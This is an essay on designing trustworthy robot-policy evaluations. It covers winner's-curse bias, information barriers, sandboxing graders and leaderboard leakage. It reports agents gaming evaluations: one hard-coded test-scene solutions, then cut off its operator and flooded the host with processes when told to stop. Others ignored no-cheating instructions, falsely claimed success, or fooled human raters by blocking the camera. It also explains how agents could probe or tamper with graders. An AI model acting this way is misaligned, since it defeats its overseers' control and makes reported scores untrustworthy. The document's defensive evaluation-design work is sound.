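A reported success rate also depends on luck, so developers who test many versions of a policy and publish the highest score are partly selecting for lucky results. Yu (2026), in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, describes an automated system for improving robot policies and finds that choosing the best of 27 evaluations of 100 episodes each overstates the winner's success rate by 9.8 points.

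Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same figure. The standard error of a success rate over n episodes is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 5 points for 100 episodes and a success rate near 56%. If 27 versions are equally good, the highest of their scores will on average be about two standard errors, or 10 points, too high. This can happen even if every verdict is correct and the developers have never seen the key. With 400 episodes per version, the overstatement would be about half as large.

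Yu also re-tested two saved versions that had recorded 48% and 53%, and both scored 46.0% on fresh episodes. Stopping a comparison as soon as the new version looks significantly better causes a similar problem. In Yu's simulations, this promoted versions with no real improvement 16% of the time, about three times the intended rate. Li and colleagues point out that the choice of scenes isn't the only source of noise in these tests. When Yu repeated one simulated evaluation with the same random seeds, 22 of 100 episodes ended differently.

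The effect grows when developers keep selecting on the same small test. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and kept any rewrite that scored higher. The final score exceeded accuracy on questions not used for selection by 13 to 20 points when the test had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

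Testing the chosen policy on fresh rollouts removes the luck from its score, but not the grader's errors. Choosing by reported success rate favours policies whose failures the grader marks as successes, such as closing an empty drawer, and the same grader will make those errors again on the fresh rollouts. A person therefore needs to label a random sample of the new rollouts before anyone publishes the score.

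## What may pass from the demonstrations to the grader

An information barrier is a rule, built into the design of an evaluation, about what may pass between its sides. A grader needs a standard, and here the standard comes from the demonstrations, so a barrier between the demonstrations and the grader has to let the answer key through and block everything else.

### The design rule

Let D be the demonstrations, K the answer key and R the recording of a rollout. The evaluator works out the key, K = k(D), before anyone has seen a rollout. The grader then gives the verdict

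V = g(R, K).

The demonstrations do not appear in this formula. If two sets of demonstrations lead to the same key, every rollout must therefore get the same verdict with either set:

if k(D₁) = k(D₂), then g(R, k(D₁)) = g(R, k(D₂)) for every R.

Suppose the evaluator of the mug task records twenty more demonstrations, with a left-handed demonstrator who uses the bottom drawer, and derives the same answer key from them. Swapping one set for the other should not change any verdict. If the grader's prompt includes a demonstration frame, the swap changes the prompt and may change some verdicts. A VLM sometimes gives different answers to the same question, so for a VLM grader, the swap should not change the probability of any verdict.

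The grader, g, must not depend on the demonstrations either. If someone writes the grader's prompt after watching all twenty recordings, they may mention the top drawer without noticing. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* also breaks this rule, because it tuned its instruction on three demonstrations.

Computer scientists call this kind of requirement noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined it in *Security Policies and Security Models*. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. This means that deleting the first group's commands from any sequence of commands must not change what the second group sees.

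Full noninterference would rule out the key, because the key affects the verdicts. But Goguen and Meseguer also describe a policy in which two groups may communicate only through a named channel. In a robot evaluation, the groups are the reference side and the grading side, and the channel is the publication of the key. Deleting everything else the reference side does should leave the verdicts unchanged. The definition covers manual procedures as well as computers, so it rules out a demonstrator telling the evaluator in conversation which drawer to watch.

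### Smuggling demonstrations through the key

The formula does not limit what the key contains, so an evaluator could copy all twenty recordings into a file, call it the key, and still satisfy the formula.

Sabelfeld and Myers address the same difficulty in computer programs in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*. Some programs have to reveal a little secret information to work. A login screen, for instance, reveals that a wrong guess is not the password. Their rule is that if two sets of secrets give the same values for everything the program deliberately releases, an outsider must not be able to tell them apart. The design rule above is the same rule, with the demonstrations as the secrets and the key as the released value.

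They also show how someone could abuse a permitted release. A program may publish the average of a company's salaries but no individual salary. If an attacker overwrites every salary with one employee's before running the program, the published average is that employee's salary. An evaluator could do something similar by accident. A method that keeps only the facts all demonstrations share will drop the demonstrator's habits if the demonstrations vary. With a single demonstration, the method keeps every fact, so the answer key describes that one performance, habits included.

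To prevent such attacks, Sabelfeld and Myers use an automatic check that rejects any program that changes a variable before releasing a value computed from it. An evaluator can do the equivalent by deciding which demonstrations count, and recording why any were excluded, before extracting the key.

### What belongs in the key

A good test for each line of an answer key is whether the person who wrote the instruction could justify that line without pointing to a demonstration. Outcomes the instruction asks for pass this test, as do reasonable tolerances. Requirements about the route, such as keeping a tote upright, pass if the task needs them.

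The time limit belongs in the key too, because otherwise whoever stops the robot sets the standard. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute LBM Team, 2025) tested robot policies trained on many tasks, both on physical robots and in simulation. The operator decided when to end a physical attempt, while the simulator stopped at a fixed time. On a task that involved turning a mug the right way up, policies did better on the physical robot than in simulation. When the researchers cut the physical attempts off at the simulator's limit, the success rate dropped to a similarly low level.

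The key that the evaluator worked out for the mug task is permitted. Written out for the grader, it reads:

1. At the end, the mug is inside one of the cabinet's drawers.
2. The drawer containing the mug is open by less than 1 cm.
3. Both conditions hold for one second with no hand touching the drawer.
4. The robot finishes within two minutes.
5. Any drawer, either hand and any order of events are acceptable.

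A forbidden key could contain these lines instead:

| Forbidden line | What it takes from the demonstrations | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| "The scene should end up like the attached picture." | A frame | Passing an empty, closed drawer |
| "The mug stays within 5 cm of the attached path." | A trajectory | Failing a robot that uses the middle drawer |
| "The drawer closes 20 to 35 seconds after the start." | Timing | Failing a slow but successful robot |
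| "The robot opens the drawer with its right hand, then lifts the mug." | The demonstrator's method | Failing a robot that lifts the mug first |
| "Attempts like this one nearly always succeed." | An expected verdict | Passing a rollout when the view is unclear |

A grader may still need a picture to know which object is the mug. The evaluator can photograph the mug alone, away from the cabinet, because a frame from a demonstration would also show where the mug ended up.

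Models do not reliably separate what objects look like from where they are and how they move. In *PyRUA-DataFarm* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), coding agents produce robot training data in simulation, and a video model then makes the footage look real. The video model uses real photographs as references for appearance, but it must not copy positions, layout or motion from them. Given the photographs and the simulator footage without further controls, a video model mostly reproduced the scene in the photographs. The motion in its output had a correlation of 0.07 with the simulated motion, compared with 0.74 for the full method. The comparison used three episodes and a model that generates video rather than grading it, but it is still a reason to keep demonstration frames away from a grader, even if they are only meant to show what the objects look like.

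### Separate authors and a frozen key

Zhang and colleagues' division of work between agents also closely follows the design rule. Their system starts with one short recording of the robot in the scene and a description of the task, including its success condition. The agents use the recording to reconstruct the scene and the cameras, but do not extract robot actions from it.

One agent then writes a contract that lists the stages of the task, the conditions for completing each one, and forbidden shortcuts, such as making an object jump to its destination. A second agent turns the contract into a judge, the program that will grade attempts, and prepares bad examples to test it. After the system freezes the judge, a third agent starts writing the controller that performs the task. This agent can request trial runs and see the judge's verdict on each, but cannot read the judge's code. The finished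 controller must pass from starting positions that the agent has not practised on. In one of the five tasks, which is very similar to the mug task, the robot must put a block in a drawer and close it.

Someone who writes the judge after the controller could fit the judge's conditions to whatever the controller does. An evaluator who writes an answer key after watching rollouts could do the same. If one agent wrote both the judge and the controller, any misunderstanding of the task would probably affect both in the same way, and the controller would pass.

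Freezing a key requires a way to notice changes. Zhang and colleagues record a hash of every instruction file that an agent loads. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice any edit changes it. Their reviewing agents have the same file permissions as the agents they review, so the system detects edits to reviewed files but does not prevent them. Detection is usually enough for a key if someone compares the hashes before publishing and discards any verdicts made with an altered version. Hashing does not help against a policy that only reads the key, because reading a file does not change its hash.

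In 100 physical trials, policies trained only on the resulting data succeeded 93 times, and policies trained on the same number of human-guided demonstrations succeeded 84 times. The judges must therefore have accepted mostly useful attempts. But the researchers did not test a version in which the controller's author could read the judge, so the result does not show how much the separation contributed.

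### One question at a time

In ScaleEvals, Sandhu and colleagues give the VLM grader each yes-or-no question, or milestone, separately, along with the video frames in timed batches. The grader does not see the instruction, the other milestones, or its earlier answers, so it can't infer from the marker later reaching the cup that the robot must have picked it up.

Before each rollout, another VLM looks at the scene and writes the instruction and two to four yes-or-no milestones, using a curated set of examples as a guide. The key is therefore fixed before the rollout, as required, and there are no demonstrations to leak because the milestones don't come from any. However, if the VLM misreads the scene, the mistake can end up in both the instruction and the milestones. Automatic checks confirm that the objects are visible and the task is safe, but no person reviews the milestones before the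 robot starts.

People agreed with the grader on 90.7% of the 1,454 answers they checked. The grader credited 94.5% of the milestones that the robots had reached, but the robots had not reached a third of the milestones it credited. Together, these figures imply that the robots had reached about 18% of the milestones and that the grader wrongly credited about 10% of the rest. The errors were concentrated in tasks that involved rotating objects or moving hinged and sliding parts, such as drawers. Correcting them lowered all five policies' scores but did not change their ranking.

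Sandhu and colleagues do not report a comparison with a grader that sees the instruction, so these figures do not measure the benefit of hiding it. The wording of the prompt may also weaken the barrier. Each question names the hoped-for event, and the grader must list the times at which it "observed the action", as if the action must have happened. The grader also has to answer yes or no before giving its evidence, so it may look for evidence to support that answer.

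### Recording the observation before showing the standard

Forensic scientists have studied this order of events with human examiners, who compare a trace from a crime scene, such as a smudged fingerprint, with a sample from a suspect. An examiner who has already seen the suspect's print may find its features in the smudge.

As a remedy in DNA analysis, Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008) proposed in *Sequential Unmasking* that the examiner interpret the trace and document the result before seeing the suspect's sample. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes a later version, linear sequential unmasking, which also limits how far examiners can change their first analysis after seeing the sample and has them document any changes. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024) explains an expanded version that also covers other relevant information. In this version,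 examiners start with the information that is least likely to bias them, most objective and most relevant.

The FBI moved in this direction after wrongly identifying a man called Mayfield from a fingerprint. According to *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025), the change was at least partly a response to an official finding that circular reasoning had contributed to the error.

There is good evidence that confirmation bias influences forensic examiners. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found 29 studies showing this, across 14 disciplines. It also names ambiguity as one of the main factors that determine whether bias affects a decision. These studies are stronger evidence that bias occurs than that limiting what examiners see prevents it. In *Authors' Response* (2009), Krane and colleagues agreed that researchers still had to measure how much such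 effects change the interpretation of DNA tests, but thought it foolish to assume in the meantime that there were none.

The method can be difficult to apply outside a laboratory. *Decision-making at the crime scene* (2026) finds it unclear how investigators at a crime scene could work this way. It is easier in robot evaluation, because a VLM receives every word and image through its prompt.

For the mug task, the evaluator could split the grading into two steps. The VLM first receives only the frames and neutral questions about where the mug is at the end, how far open each drawer is, and whether a hand is touching any of them. The evaluator saves the answers, and then a short program, or a second model without access to the video, compares them with the key. In the jammed-drawer rollout, the VLM might report that the mug is in the top drawer and the drawer is open by two or three centimetres,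 and the program would fail the attempt. The evaluator never gives the VLM the one-centimetre limit, so the limit can't influence its estimate.

When Zhao and Yang asked VLMs to describe the visible changes before judging a clip, the models remained vulnerable to false log lines. But this did not test unmasking, because the false line was already in the prompt when the models wrote their descriptions. Unmasking would have withheld it until the description was complete. We don't yet know whether that helps a robot grader, and a VLM may not be able to measure a one-centimetre gap from a camera across the room, whatever the order of the questions.

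### Hiding which policy is running

A verdict that depends only on the recording and the key cannot depend on whose policy is running. Human evaluators should therefore be blinded to the policy's identity, as in *RoboArena*. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also recommend blinding, along with alternating the competing policies within one session.

Alternating between policies also protects against changes in the surroundings. In the shirt-folding test, one policy succeeded in 13 of 20 rollouts from four starting arrangements. After the lab was reorganised, it failed all eight rollouts from the same arrangements. Testing one policy before the reorganisation and its rival afterwards would have made the rival look much worse for reasons unrelated to the policy.

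The Toyota team's study does this on a large scale. It groups the physical trials into bundles, each with one starting arrangement and one run of every policy, in random order. The evaluator restores the scene between runs by matching the live camera picture to a saved image, and answers yes-or-no questions about each run without knowing which policy produced it. Each policy gets 50 runs per task and condition. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), which compares ways of fine-tuning robot policies, uses much the same procedure.

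The Toyota team also measured the reliability of its human graders. Other people re-graded about 27% of nearly 2,700 rollouts. They disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.31% of cases and with the answers to individual questions in 6.25%. People sometimes disagree even when they answer written questions and do not know which policy they are grading, so an evaluator should not expect a VLM to match a single person's verdicts every time.

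An evaluator can easily hide a policy's name from a VLM grader by removing it from file names, on-screen text and the prompt. But a policy that learned from the demonstrations may still move in a recognisable way, and the evaluator can't remove the movement from the recording.

### What the grader loses

Zhou and colleagues' maths graders became much more accurate when given a worked solution, so withholding information can make grading less accurate. A question can also become ambiguous when the grader sees it alone. Suppose an evaluator splits the mug key into "Is the mug in a drawer?" and "Is the drawer closed?" The robot leaves the mug in the open top drawer and closes the middle one. A grader that sees only the second question may look at the middle drawer and answer yes, and the rollout passes.

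The evaluator can fix this by asking about both conditions together, or by inserting the first answer into the second question, as in "Is the top drawer closed?" The second option lets one verdict influence the next, but it passes on only the name of a drawer. If the scene contains two mugs, the grader also needs to know which one the instruction means. Such details belong in the key, and withholding them only causes errors. It helps to test the questions on a few practice recordings first, to see whether someone who has never watched the demonstrations can answer them.

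Freezing has a different drawback: it leaves errors such as the three-centimetre tolerance in place. Zhang and colleagues report a standard with a similar gap. In one run of their system, the reviewing agent approved five simulated episodes of a robot beating a drum. The researchers later found that four of them exceeded the robot's joint speed limit, which the reviewer had not checked. In a separate run with another model, the reviewer detected the same defect and rejected the first five episodes.

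### Revising a key without fitting it to the results

An evaluator who finds such an error has to change the key, but has usually found it by looking at rollouts. The new key then depends on R, so the evaluator can no longer claim to have chosen it in advance.

Suppose two policies each make 100 attempts at the mug task. Under the frozen key, the first passes 61 times and the second 58. The evaluator notices that nine of the second policy's failures left the drawer between 1 and 1.4 cm open, and none of the first policy's did. Raising the tolerance to 1.5 cm would give the second policy 67 passes, putting it ahead. The evaluator may sincerely believe that 1.5 cm is closed enough, but probably wouldn't have considered changing the tolerance if those nine rollouts had failed in another way.

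A change to the grader is easier to defend if the reason for it comes from the instruction or the task. If a robot breaks the mug by dropping it into the drawer, the evaluator can require that the mug be intact, because nobody who asks for a mug to be put away wants it broken. That reason applies whichever policy broke the mug.

The evaluator can reduce the risk further by leaving the decision on the change to someone who has seen neither the policy names nor the total scores. That person should be given only a description of the problem and the instruction. In Zhang and colleagues' system, an agent that proposes a change to the shared rules cannot evaluate or activate it. The Toyota team used a simple test that did not depend on the policy to decide what to correct. The team looked for rollouts where the recorded verdict disagreed with the evaluator's own answers to the detailed questions,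 and changed five rollouts in a single round of corrections.

Once the new key has a version number and a written reason, the evaluator should use it to re-grade every rollout of every policy, including those that passed. Zhang and colleagues apply this principle throughout their system. If a check finds a fault in an early stage, the system invalidates that stage and everything that depended on it, but keeps the earlier attempts on record. It also limits how many times this can happen, so that stages can't be revised endlessly until something passes.

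The rollouts that revealed the problem are now development data. The cleanest solution is to freeze the second version and test both policies again on fresh rollouts. If that isn't practical, the evaluator can publish the scores under both versions, 61 to 58 with the original tolerance and 61 to 67 with the new one. Readers would then see that the ranking depends on half a centimetre of tolerance. A pilot with a policy outside the comparison could have exposed the problem earlier, when changing the tolerance would not have favoured either side.

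## Keeping the key and the grader out of the policy's reach

Even if the demonstrations are kept away from the grader, a coding agent could open the file that holds the key, or a developer could work out the key by submitting one policy after another. An evaluator can ask them not to do this or design the evaluation to prevent it.

### Why an instruction is weaker than a boundary

*RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which coding agents repeatedly rewrite a robot control program and keep the versions that score well. In an early run, one agent wrote fixed solutions for individual test scenes. When the researchers told it to stop, it cut off the operator's remote connection and swamped the host computer with self-copying processes. From this single incident, the researchers concluded that instructions alone cannot contain an agent that is optimizing for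 a score. Tsui and colleagues' agent had also ignored an instruction not to cheat.

Even an agent that nearly always obeys the instruction is a problem in a long search. The main *RHO* run went through 200 generations of programs. If an agent ignored the instruction in 1% of generations, independently each time, the chance of at least one violation would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A method that keeps high-scoring versions would then tend to keep the version produced by the violation.

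Elmaaroufi and colleagues therefore removed the evaluator's source code, the judging prompts and the list of test scenes from the agent's workspace. The agent's programs reach the simulator through a separate proxy, which forwards only calls on an approved list. Another check rejects any version that has altered the evaluator's files. The team chose an approved list because running every service in its own container would have been slower, but a permitted call that returned too much would still leak information.

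The final program succeeded in 49 of the 70 trials used in the search and in 490 of all 700 trials, a 70% success rate in both cases. A program that relied on memorised solutions would have had a higher success rate on the search trials than on the full set.

### Who may read what, and when

The table below shows one workable way to divide access for a test like the mug task. "Practice" means scenes the evaluator has released for development, and the benchmark "retires" when no one will compete on it again.

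| | Demonstrations | Key | Simulator state | Camera images | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Key author** | Before the key freezes | Writes it, then freezes it | From demonstrations only | From demonstrations only | After the test |
| **Grader** | Never | While grading | While grading, if the grader is a program | While grading | Produces them |
| **Policy** | Those released for training | Never | In training only, with disclosure | From its own cameras | In practice only |
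| **Developers** | Those released for training | After the benchmark retires | In practice only | In practice; test recordings after it retires | Each one in practice; only the total from the test |
| **Report** | Describes them; full set after retirement | Full text after retirement | Test records after retirement | Test recordings after retirement | Total at once; individual verdicts after retirement |

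The policy and its developers need separate rows because a sandbox restricts only the policy, not a developer who has read the key.

### Two tiers of data

*World In-Context Learning* describes a boundary of this kind in detail. Its system, RoboScript, gives a language model one demonstration of a task and lets it practise in simulation. The lessons go into a text file called a Task Memory, which the system freezes before testing the model on new scenes. The best model succeeded in 83.4% of 1,000 episodes on RoboTwin 2.0. *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* sorts the data into two tiers:

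| Deployable | Privileged |
|---|---|
| Colour and depth images from head and wrist cameras | Exact object positions and orientations |
| Camera calibration | Object meshes and annotations |
| Joint readings, joint commands and gripper openings | Contacts, and the state of hinges and sliding parts |
| Feedback from the motion planner | The true outline of each object in the images |
| The instruction and the number of steps taken | The success check and expert trajectories |

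The agent's code can reach the simulator only through an interface that returns deployable data. Only the part of the system that starts episodes and judges success has an interface to the privileged tier. Another program, between the model and its tools, fixes the list of available tools when an episode starts. During evaluation it refuses every privileged call, including any that a permitted tool makes on the model's behalf. Otherwise a tool for finding the mug could look up the mug's exact position and return it as if it had come from a camera.

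The system also filters observations, tool outputs and error messages. Error messages are easy to overlook, but if a movement failed and the message gave the coordinates where the gripper hit the mug, the agent would learn the mug's position. Automated tests check that every evaluation stage blocks privileged tools and that only one module can access privileged state.

The separation is less strict during learning. After a failed rehearsal, a reviewing model receives a diagnosis based on the simulator's true state and edits the Task Memory. A checking program then rejects any memory that contains absolute positions, evaluator terms, scene identifiers or a fixed choice of arm. According to the main text, acting agents see only deployable data, but the appendix describes the acting agent as having privileged tools in the first stage of learning, when it practises on the demonstrated scene.

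The extra access seems to have made little difference. On ten tasks, a version that learned without the true object states or the diagnoses succeeded in 86.5% of episodes, compared with 86.0% for the full system. Both versions still received the official success signal during learning.

Before the agent declares a task finished, it compares the scene with the last frames of the demonstration. This is acceptable because the policy is meant to have the demonstration, though it would be wrong for a grader. The comparison earns no credit, because only the simulator's success check counts. In 47 of the best model's 166 failed episodes, the agent's check accepted a scene that the simulator's rejected. Counting those 47 as successes would have raised the score from 83.4% to 88.1%.

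### Feedback from someone who can see the answer

*Skill2Real* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also has a model with privileged access teach one without it. A model called the Proposer writes robot programs from camera images and the results of its own commands. A second model, the Verifier, receives the simulator's exact state and explains what went wrong using only terms that the Proposer could have observed. After further trials, a third model decides which lessons to keep.

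This rule restricts the wording of the feedback more than its content. It forbids "The handle is at x = 0.41" but allows "the gripper closed too far to the left", and a series of such corrections could still guide the Proposer to the handle. This guidance does no harm if the test uses new scenes and gives no such feedback. He and colleagues tested the frozen lessons on a physical arm, which has no simulator state to leak. Average completion over four tasks rose from 27.5% to 78.75%, so the lessons cannot have depended on privileged facts about the practice scenes.

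*HexaShell* strictly limits the agent's access to files but has weaker controls on what the agent is told. Two Linux security features, Landlock and seccomp, enforce its sandbox and block network access. The agent can also receive about a page of guidance for each task, which another agent drafts from records of earlier runs. A script enforces a ban on including simulator positions, internal names or the checker's thresholds in this guidance, and a person reviews every draft.

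A script can recognise a coordinate or a variable name, but it would have trouble with "press the blue button twice", which contains neither. The guidance raised the success rate on RoboDojo from 69.9% to 85.0%. Some of that gain may reflect better handling of objects, but the HexaShell team lists unstated success conditions among the things the guidance is meant to supply. On RoboDojo, the agent's prompt also includes the task's score table, with or without the guidance. To measure performance from the instruction alone, an evaluator would have to remove both the guidance and the score table.

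### Hiding the verdict during an attempt

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) built *RegHarness*, a system that supervises robot-programming agents. They define leakage as privileged data that reaches the text a model reads or the code the robot runs. Their definition covers object positions, success thresholds, numbers tuned against the simulator's true values, and facts about an episode found only in the benchmark's files. It excludes the final success signal, even if the signal reports each condition separately. Under this definition, they found no leakage in their system.

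The exclusion matters because a controller in RegHarness reads the official success check after every test of a step and ends the trial as soon as the check passes. The models do not see the result while a plan is running, but the system still benefits from stopping at the right moment. In 56 of its 260 successes on LIBERO-PRO, the trial ended after a step that the reviewing model had not approved. Without the check, the system would have continued and might have undone its success. Liu and colleagues compared five systems, all with this check, and did not run a version without it. The 86.7% success rate therefore does not measure how often RegHarness can finish a task and recognise that it has finished.

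*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) never shows the agent the verdict. Its 25 instructions state the goal but not the thresholds, and the agent has to decide for itself when to stop. A hidden verifier then judges the attempt. The main weakness is that developers could rebuild the test scenes outside the sandbox and practise on them, because the benchmark starts every attempt at a task from the same scene and its random seeds are public.

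*RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu et al., 2026) likewise keeps the success checks and grading results outside the agent's sandbox, and restricts the agent's network access to the services it needs to run. Because the agents could not read the verdicts, their claims of success could be used to measure how well they judge their own work. Depending on the model, agents wrongly claimed success on 24% to 39% of the subtasks they attempted.

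In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues deliberately gave the agent, GPT-6 Astra, its graded results. Astra wrote instructions for itself from a successful episode and revised them using the grades from earlier attempts. Its average score on five tasks rose from 53.5% to 72.0%. This is a fair measure of improvement with feedback, but 72.0% would be misleading as a score for first attempts. Showing Astra the successful episode without any grades raised the score to 73.0%, so the grades may have added little.

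### Grading in a fresh workspace

Hiding the key does not protect the grader from tampering. An agent with permission to write to the grader's files could replace the success check with one that always passes, without reading the original.

*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal et al., 2026) shows how to prevent this in mathematics. Agents must prove 341 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The agent and the grader run in separate software containers, and the grader's has no network access. When the agent finishes, the system copies only its solution files into a fresh copy of the original workspace. The grader then checks that the solution proves exactly the original statement, leaves the benchmark's definitions unchanged and uses only permitted assumptions. A second, independent program rechecks the successful proofs. Arnal and colleagues consider these checks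 necessary because an agent that knows Lean well can make a theorem trivial by redefining the objects in it.

For the mug task, the evaluator could copy the finished control program to a clean machine with an untouched simulator and run it there. Anything else the agent had changed, such as a physics setting or a process still running in the background, would stay on the old machine.

*AutoformBench* can let the agent read the exact statement it has to prove and test drafts in Lean until its budget runs out, because a valid proof of that statement is all the evaluator wants. A robot key describes its task less completely. For example, a policy that deliberately left the drawer 0.9 cm open would pass the mug key, although nobody asked for a drawer that is almost closed. A robot evaluator therefore has more reason to restrict the policy's access to the key and the grader.

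### How verdicts reveal a hidden test

Li and colleagues record whether an agent can inspect or query its judge, since either kind of access can reveal the key. With k pass-or-fail answers, an agent can distinguish up to 2ᵏ cases. Suppose an agent knows only that the limit on the drawer gap is between 0 and 16 cm. It puts the mug in, leaves the drawer 8 cm open and fails. It then tries 4 cm, 2 cm and so on, halving the remaining range each time. After eight attempts it knows the limit to within about 0.6 mm.

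The same method can reveal hidden test scenes. Suppose a test has ten scenes in a fixed order, the mug starts each one in one of four places, and the robot succeeds whenever it reaches for the correct place. A developer submits policies that ignore the camera and reach for a chosen place in each scene. If the evaluator publishes a verdict for every scene, the developer needs only three submissions to find where the mug starts in all ten. The developer tries the first place in every scene, then the second, then the third. If all three attempts fail in a scene, the mug must start in the fourth place.

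If the evaluator publishes only the total, the developer has to distinguish 4¹⁰ arrangements, or about a million, using scores with 11 possible values. That takes at least six submissions, because five can distinguish only 11⁵ arrangements, or about 161,000. Changing the answer for one scene at a time would take at most 21 submissions, and the final policy would then score ten out of ten without being able to find a mug.

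Evaluators can limit how much feedback an agent gets. In *EvoPolicyGym* (2026), where coding agents improve a control program, each agent has a fixed number of episodes and decides how many to use on each submission. But limiting feedback can make an agent much less capable. On 72 *AutoformBench* problems, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43 or 44 with all its tools and only 4 without the two that ran Lean. A sensible compromise for robots is to give plenty of feedback on practice scenes and very little on the test.

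In *The Ladder* (2015), Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a way to limit what a leaderboard reveals. Their mechanism publishes a new score, rounded to a multiple of a fixed step, only if it beats the developer's previous best by more than that step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a step of 20 percentage points, getting one more scene right out of ten doesn't change the published score, so the one-at-a-time method no longer works.

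The published score can never fall, and with that step it has six possible values from 0% to 100%. One hundred submissions can therefore produce at most about 97 million different score histories, fewer than 2²⁷, whereas 100 pass-or-fail answers could produce 2¹⁰⁰.

Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable step, the leaderboard's error after k submissions to a test of n cases is at most on the order of

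(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

The number of submissions therefore has only a small effect on the bound. For 100 submissions to a test with 1,000 scenes, the bound is about 23 percentage points, ignoring a constant factor. For a robot test with a few dozen scenes, the bound guarantees almost nothing. Developers also get no credit for improvements smaller than the step, which would include many real advances.

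### Hidden scenes and random tests

An evaluator can avoid repeated answers by using the hidden scenes only once. The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules* for 2026 take this approach in a competition with 100 simulated household tasks. Participants receive 200 human demonstrations and 20 test scenes for each task, and report their own scores on ten of those scenes. The organisers keep at least ten more hidden. After the deadline, they freeze the leaderboard and run the top five entries on the hidden scenes, so a developer who has memorised the public scenes cannot adapt to the hidden ones.

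The hidden scenes change the starting states of the objects and the robot, but the goal conditions are public and stay the same. A policy that exploits a loose condition could therefore pass in both the public and the hidden scenes. Policies may use privileged information in training but not in the evaluation. The organisers manually inspect the code that supplies observations to each policy to make sure it does not expose object positions or move anything directly.

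Participants also promise not to assemble their scores from the best of several runs, but this rule relies on trust. The cut-off at five is also a weakness, because an entry tuned to the public scenes can push a legitimate one into sixth place. The hidden test would expose the tuned entry, but the legitimate one would remain excluded.

Hidden scenes protect a particular test, but developers can still learn what kinds of task an evaluator tends to choose. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) model this as a game in which each possible task is weighted by how much it matters to society. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, a developer who wants the highest score has no reason to improve at anything else. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a private set, the developer does best by improving across all the tasks that might come up.

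Let μ be the true weights and π the developer's beliefs about how likely each task is to appear. The total variation distance, TV(μ, π), is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. Truong and colleagues prove that the developer's system falls short of the best possible one by at most

4B · TV(μ, π),

where B is the largest difference in performance between any two systems on any task. If the developer's beliefs match what matters, the shortfall is zero. The guarantee is fairly weak otherwise, because the shortfall can never exceed B anyway, so the formula says something useful only when the distance is below one quarter.

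The protection wears off as the evaluator reuses the private set. Suppose the developer starts with accurate beliefs, sees k tasks in each round and updates those beliefs accordingly. After t rounds, the bound on the shortfall is

4B · kt / (kt + |F|),

where |F| is the number of possible tasks. With 400 possible tasks and eight per round, the bound exceeds B from the 17th round and guarantees nothing after that. Using fewer tasks per round slows the leak but makes each score noisier, since the variance is roughly proportional to 1/k.

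Truong and colleagues found that an evaluator can recover some of the protection by continually adding tasks the test has neglected. In a simulation based on language models' answers to exam questions, the shortfall kept growing when the test never changed, but peaked and then declined when the evaluator corrected the test. The model assumes that developers respond perfectly to incentives, and nobody has tested it on robots. Even so, a mug test that always used the same private set of cabinets would probably become less informative each year.

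### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

A hidden key makes the evaluator's own mistakes harder to find. Huang and colleagues found RoboDojo's faulty criteria because they could read the code. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks can reduce public accountability. If the mug key had kept its three-centimetre tolerance and been hidden from outsiders, readers would have had to take the resulting scores on trust.

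One reply is to keep the key secret only while the benchmark is in use. When the evaluator retires the benchmark, it publishes the key, the demonstrations, the recordings and every verdict, so anyone can regrade the rollouts. But by then, customers may have chosen a robot based on a wrong score. Robot benchmarks are also expensive to replace, so an evaluator may be tempted never to retire one.

Releasing the key later does not prove that it is the one the grader used, so the evaluator can also publish a hash of the key before the first rollout. Anyone can then check the released key against that hash. Before hashing, the evaluator should add a long random string to the file, and release the string only with the key. Otherwise, a developer who could guess the wording of a short key could find its tolerance by hashing that wording with every value from 0 to 10 cm until one matched. A matching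 hash shows that the key has not changed, but not that the key is good.

An outside auditor can look for mistakes while the test is still running. The auditor compares the key with the instruction and runs the grader on recordings that the evaluator did not choose. The auditor has to be independent of both the evaluator and the competing developers. Readers no longer have to rely only on the organisation that runs the benchmark, but they still have to trust the auditor.

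Evaluators can also keep less of the evaluation secret. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes RoboWild, a benchmark in which a coding agent writes the grader from a public specification and a separate verifier tests it on private, labelled cases. Outsiders can then criticise the rules without seeing the cases. For the mug task, the evaluator could publish the whole key and hide only the test scenes. Huang and colleagues found that reading the criteria gave no advantage on tasks where the criteria matched the instruction, so the closer the key is to the instruction, the less the evaluator gains by hiding it.

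## Policies that pass the grader without doing the task

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots without writing down what counted as success. People compared pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the robot's policy learned to raise the predicted rating. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead held its hand in front of the object, blocking the camera's view, which looked like a grasp on video. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons during training stops a policy from exploiting errors in the network, but that could not help here because the people misjudged the grasp. The researchers added thick white lines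 to the scene to help people judge depth.

### How selection finds a blind spot

That robot had no answer key or file to read, so an information barrier would not have stopped it. It needed only the grader's ratings, and developers can't improve a policy without ratings of some kind. They keep the version with the highest score, or train the policy to repeat whatever the grader accepted. If the grader regularly accepts a certain kind of failure, both methods favour policies that fail in that way.

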